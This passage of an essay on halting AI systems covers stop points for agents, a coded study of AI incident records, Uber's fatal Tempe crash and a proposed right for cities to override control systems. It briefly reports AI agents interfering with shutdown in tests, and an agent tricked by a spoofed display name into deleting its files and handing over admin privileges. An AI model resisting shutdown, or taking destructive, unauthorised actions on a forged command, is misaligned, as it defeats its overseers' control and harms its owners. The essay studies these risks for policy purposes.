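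When an agency publishes its reasons for a stop, a court can also review them. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced it with another that had the same effect, so the companies that had sued gained little. Still, the department had to defend its reasoning in public, which the Commerce Department did not have to do in June 2026.

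### Where to stop an AI agent

Perez identifies six places where someone might halt an agent: the model, its connections to other services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If the deployer shuts down the agent's program, the model remains available to other customers. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. Cutting the power may destroy the logs, and it won't undo emails or payments the agent has already sent.

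Some AI agents have interfered with shutdown in tests, so a stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. An operator can instead cancel the agent's passwords or close its network connection.

An agent can also obey too easily. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut itself down. The agent did so, and also deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A remote command needs proof of who sent it, unlike a press of an escalator's stop button.

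Perez proposes that the law require each company controlling one of these places to maintain a working stop. In an emergency, a public agency could order several companies to act together. Each order would give reasons, set out the conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it. The design is sensible but would be hard to enforce when the companies are in different countries.

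### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Of 1,400 incidents, he set aside 187 in which AI was only incidental. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80 percent.

Of the 241 stops, companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government agencies ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. In another 34, platforms or infrastructure companies cut off the system. Only 32 involved a technical cutoff inside the system, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch".

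In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, Perez judged that a stop was possible in principle but that either the legal authority or the technology was missing.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

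A new legal power would therefore probably help more with a biased scoring system than with a robot that doesn't detect a child in its path.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. Each classified every incident using the same definitions, without seeing the other's answers. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of the retained incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60 percent. These percentages make the agreement look stronger than it was, because most incidents had no stop and two careless coders would often agree by choosing that answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on what had stopped the system and 0.32 on whether a stop was feasible.

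Perez resolved the disagreements using rules he had fixed beforehand. He also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models agreed, and changed five. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove an answer is right. The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain, because Perez has no agreement figure for it and classified deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap by convention. Someone who thinks the main problem is that software can't reliably detect deepfakes would count many of those cases as missing technology instead.

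The 80 percent figure also doesn't measure how often people fail to stop malfunctioning AI systems, because the database collects things that went wrong. A technician who switches off a faulty system before it does harm will seldom appear in it. Some of the harms, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, also happened too quickly for anyone to use legal authority to stop the system.

Perez's definition of a stop is hard to apply consistently. After a security robot hit a child in a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. But he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, which came after one of its cars had killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona.

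### A supervisor without a useful warning

Uber had switched off the Tempe car's factory-fitted automatic braking and relied on its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to act in an emergency.

Uber's system also delayed its own emergency response. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, it detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the crash, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay meant to prevent needless hard stops after false alarms. The alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left, when the car was about 11 feet from Herzberg. A driver relying on that alert would have had no time to avoid the crash, although Vasquez was looking at her phone and a driver watching the road could have reacted much earlier.

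In the EU, separate vehicle rules would cover such a car, not Articles 14 and 26. But the Tempe case shows how a company could satisfy the basic idea of Article 14(4)(e) and still have poor oversight. Uber's car had a person in charge who could stop it, but its alert came too late to help her.

Ben Green criticized this kind of arrangement in a 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. According to Perez, the study concluded that the policies made the algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a human check that people can't perform. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight would work before they relied on it. The study predates the AI Act's final text, which requires trained overseers but doesn't require a deployer to test whether they catch mistakes. The experiments on AI advice suggest such tests would be worthwhile, because people's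 performance varied so much from task to task.

### A right to override city systems

Oversight rules usually give the organization that runs a system the power to stop it. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposed extending this power to the city and its residents for systems that control traffic lights, electricity and public buildings.

The proposal sets three levels of authority to pause a system. A duty engineer could pause it for up to four hours for an immediate safety risk. A city official could pause it for up to 72 hours if measurements of fairness, accessibility or service crossed an agreed threshold. A civic board that included community representatives could pause it for up to 30 days for serious or persistent harm, with a public notice and a plan to reduce the harm. During each pause, the system would run in a simpler mode that the city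 had already tested, such as fixed traffic-light timing with a walk signal in every cycle.

One measurement compares how badly a power shortage affects different groups:

disparity = (share of demand unmet in the protected group) / (share of demand unmet among everyone else)

If people with medical needs lost 6 percent of their electricity and everyone else lost 4 percent, the disparity would be 1.5. That is above the suggested limit of 1.2, so the city could step in.

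In a simulated shortage, the override reduced the disparity from 5.61 to 0.69 without changing the total amount of electricity cut. It raised other customers' unmet demand from about 27 to 62 megawatt-hours. In a traffic simulation, the typical pedestrian's wait fell from 90 to 56 seconds, while the average vehicle's delay rose by six seconds.

These results come from invented data. The original electricity controller disadvantaged the protected group, and the replacement had a built-in cap on disparity, so the improvement mostly confirms that the cap works as designed. A real city would also have faulty measurements and disputes about who belongs in the protected group.

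The proposal answers Perez's questions about authority and evidence better than most AI laws do, and it gives weight to what residents know. Its time limits would prevent a board from blocking a useful system indefinitely. But a 30-day hold could end before anyone has fixed the problem, so a city would also need an independent check before turning the system back on.
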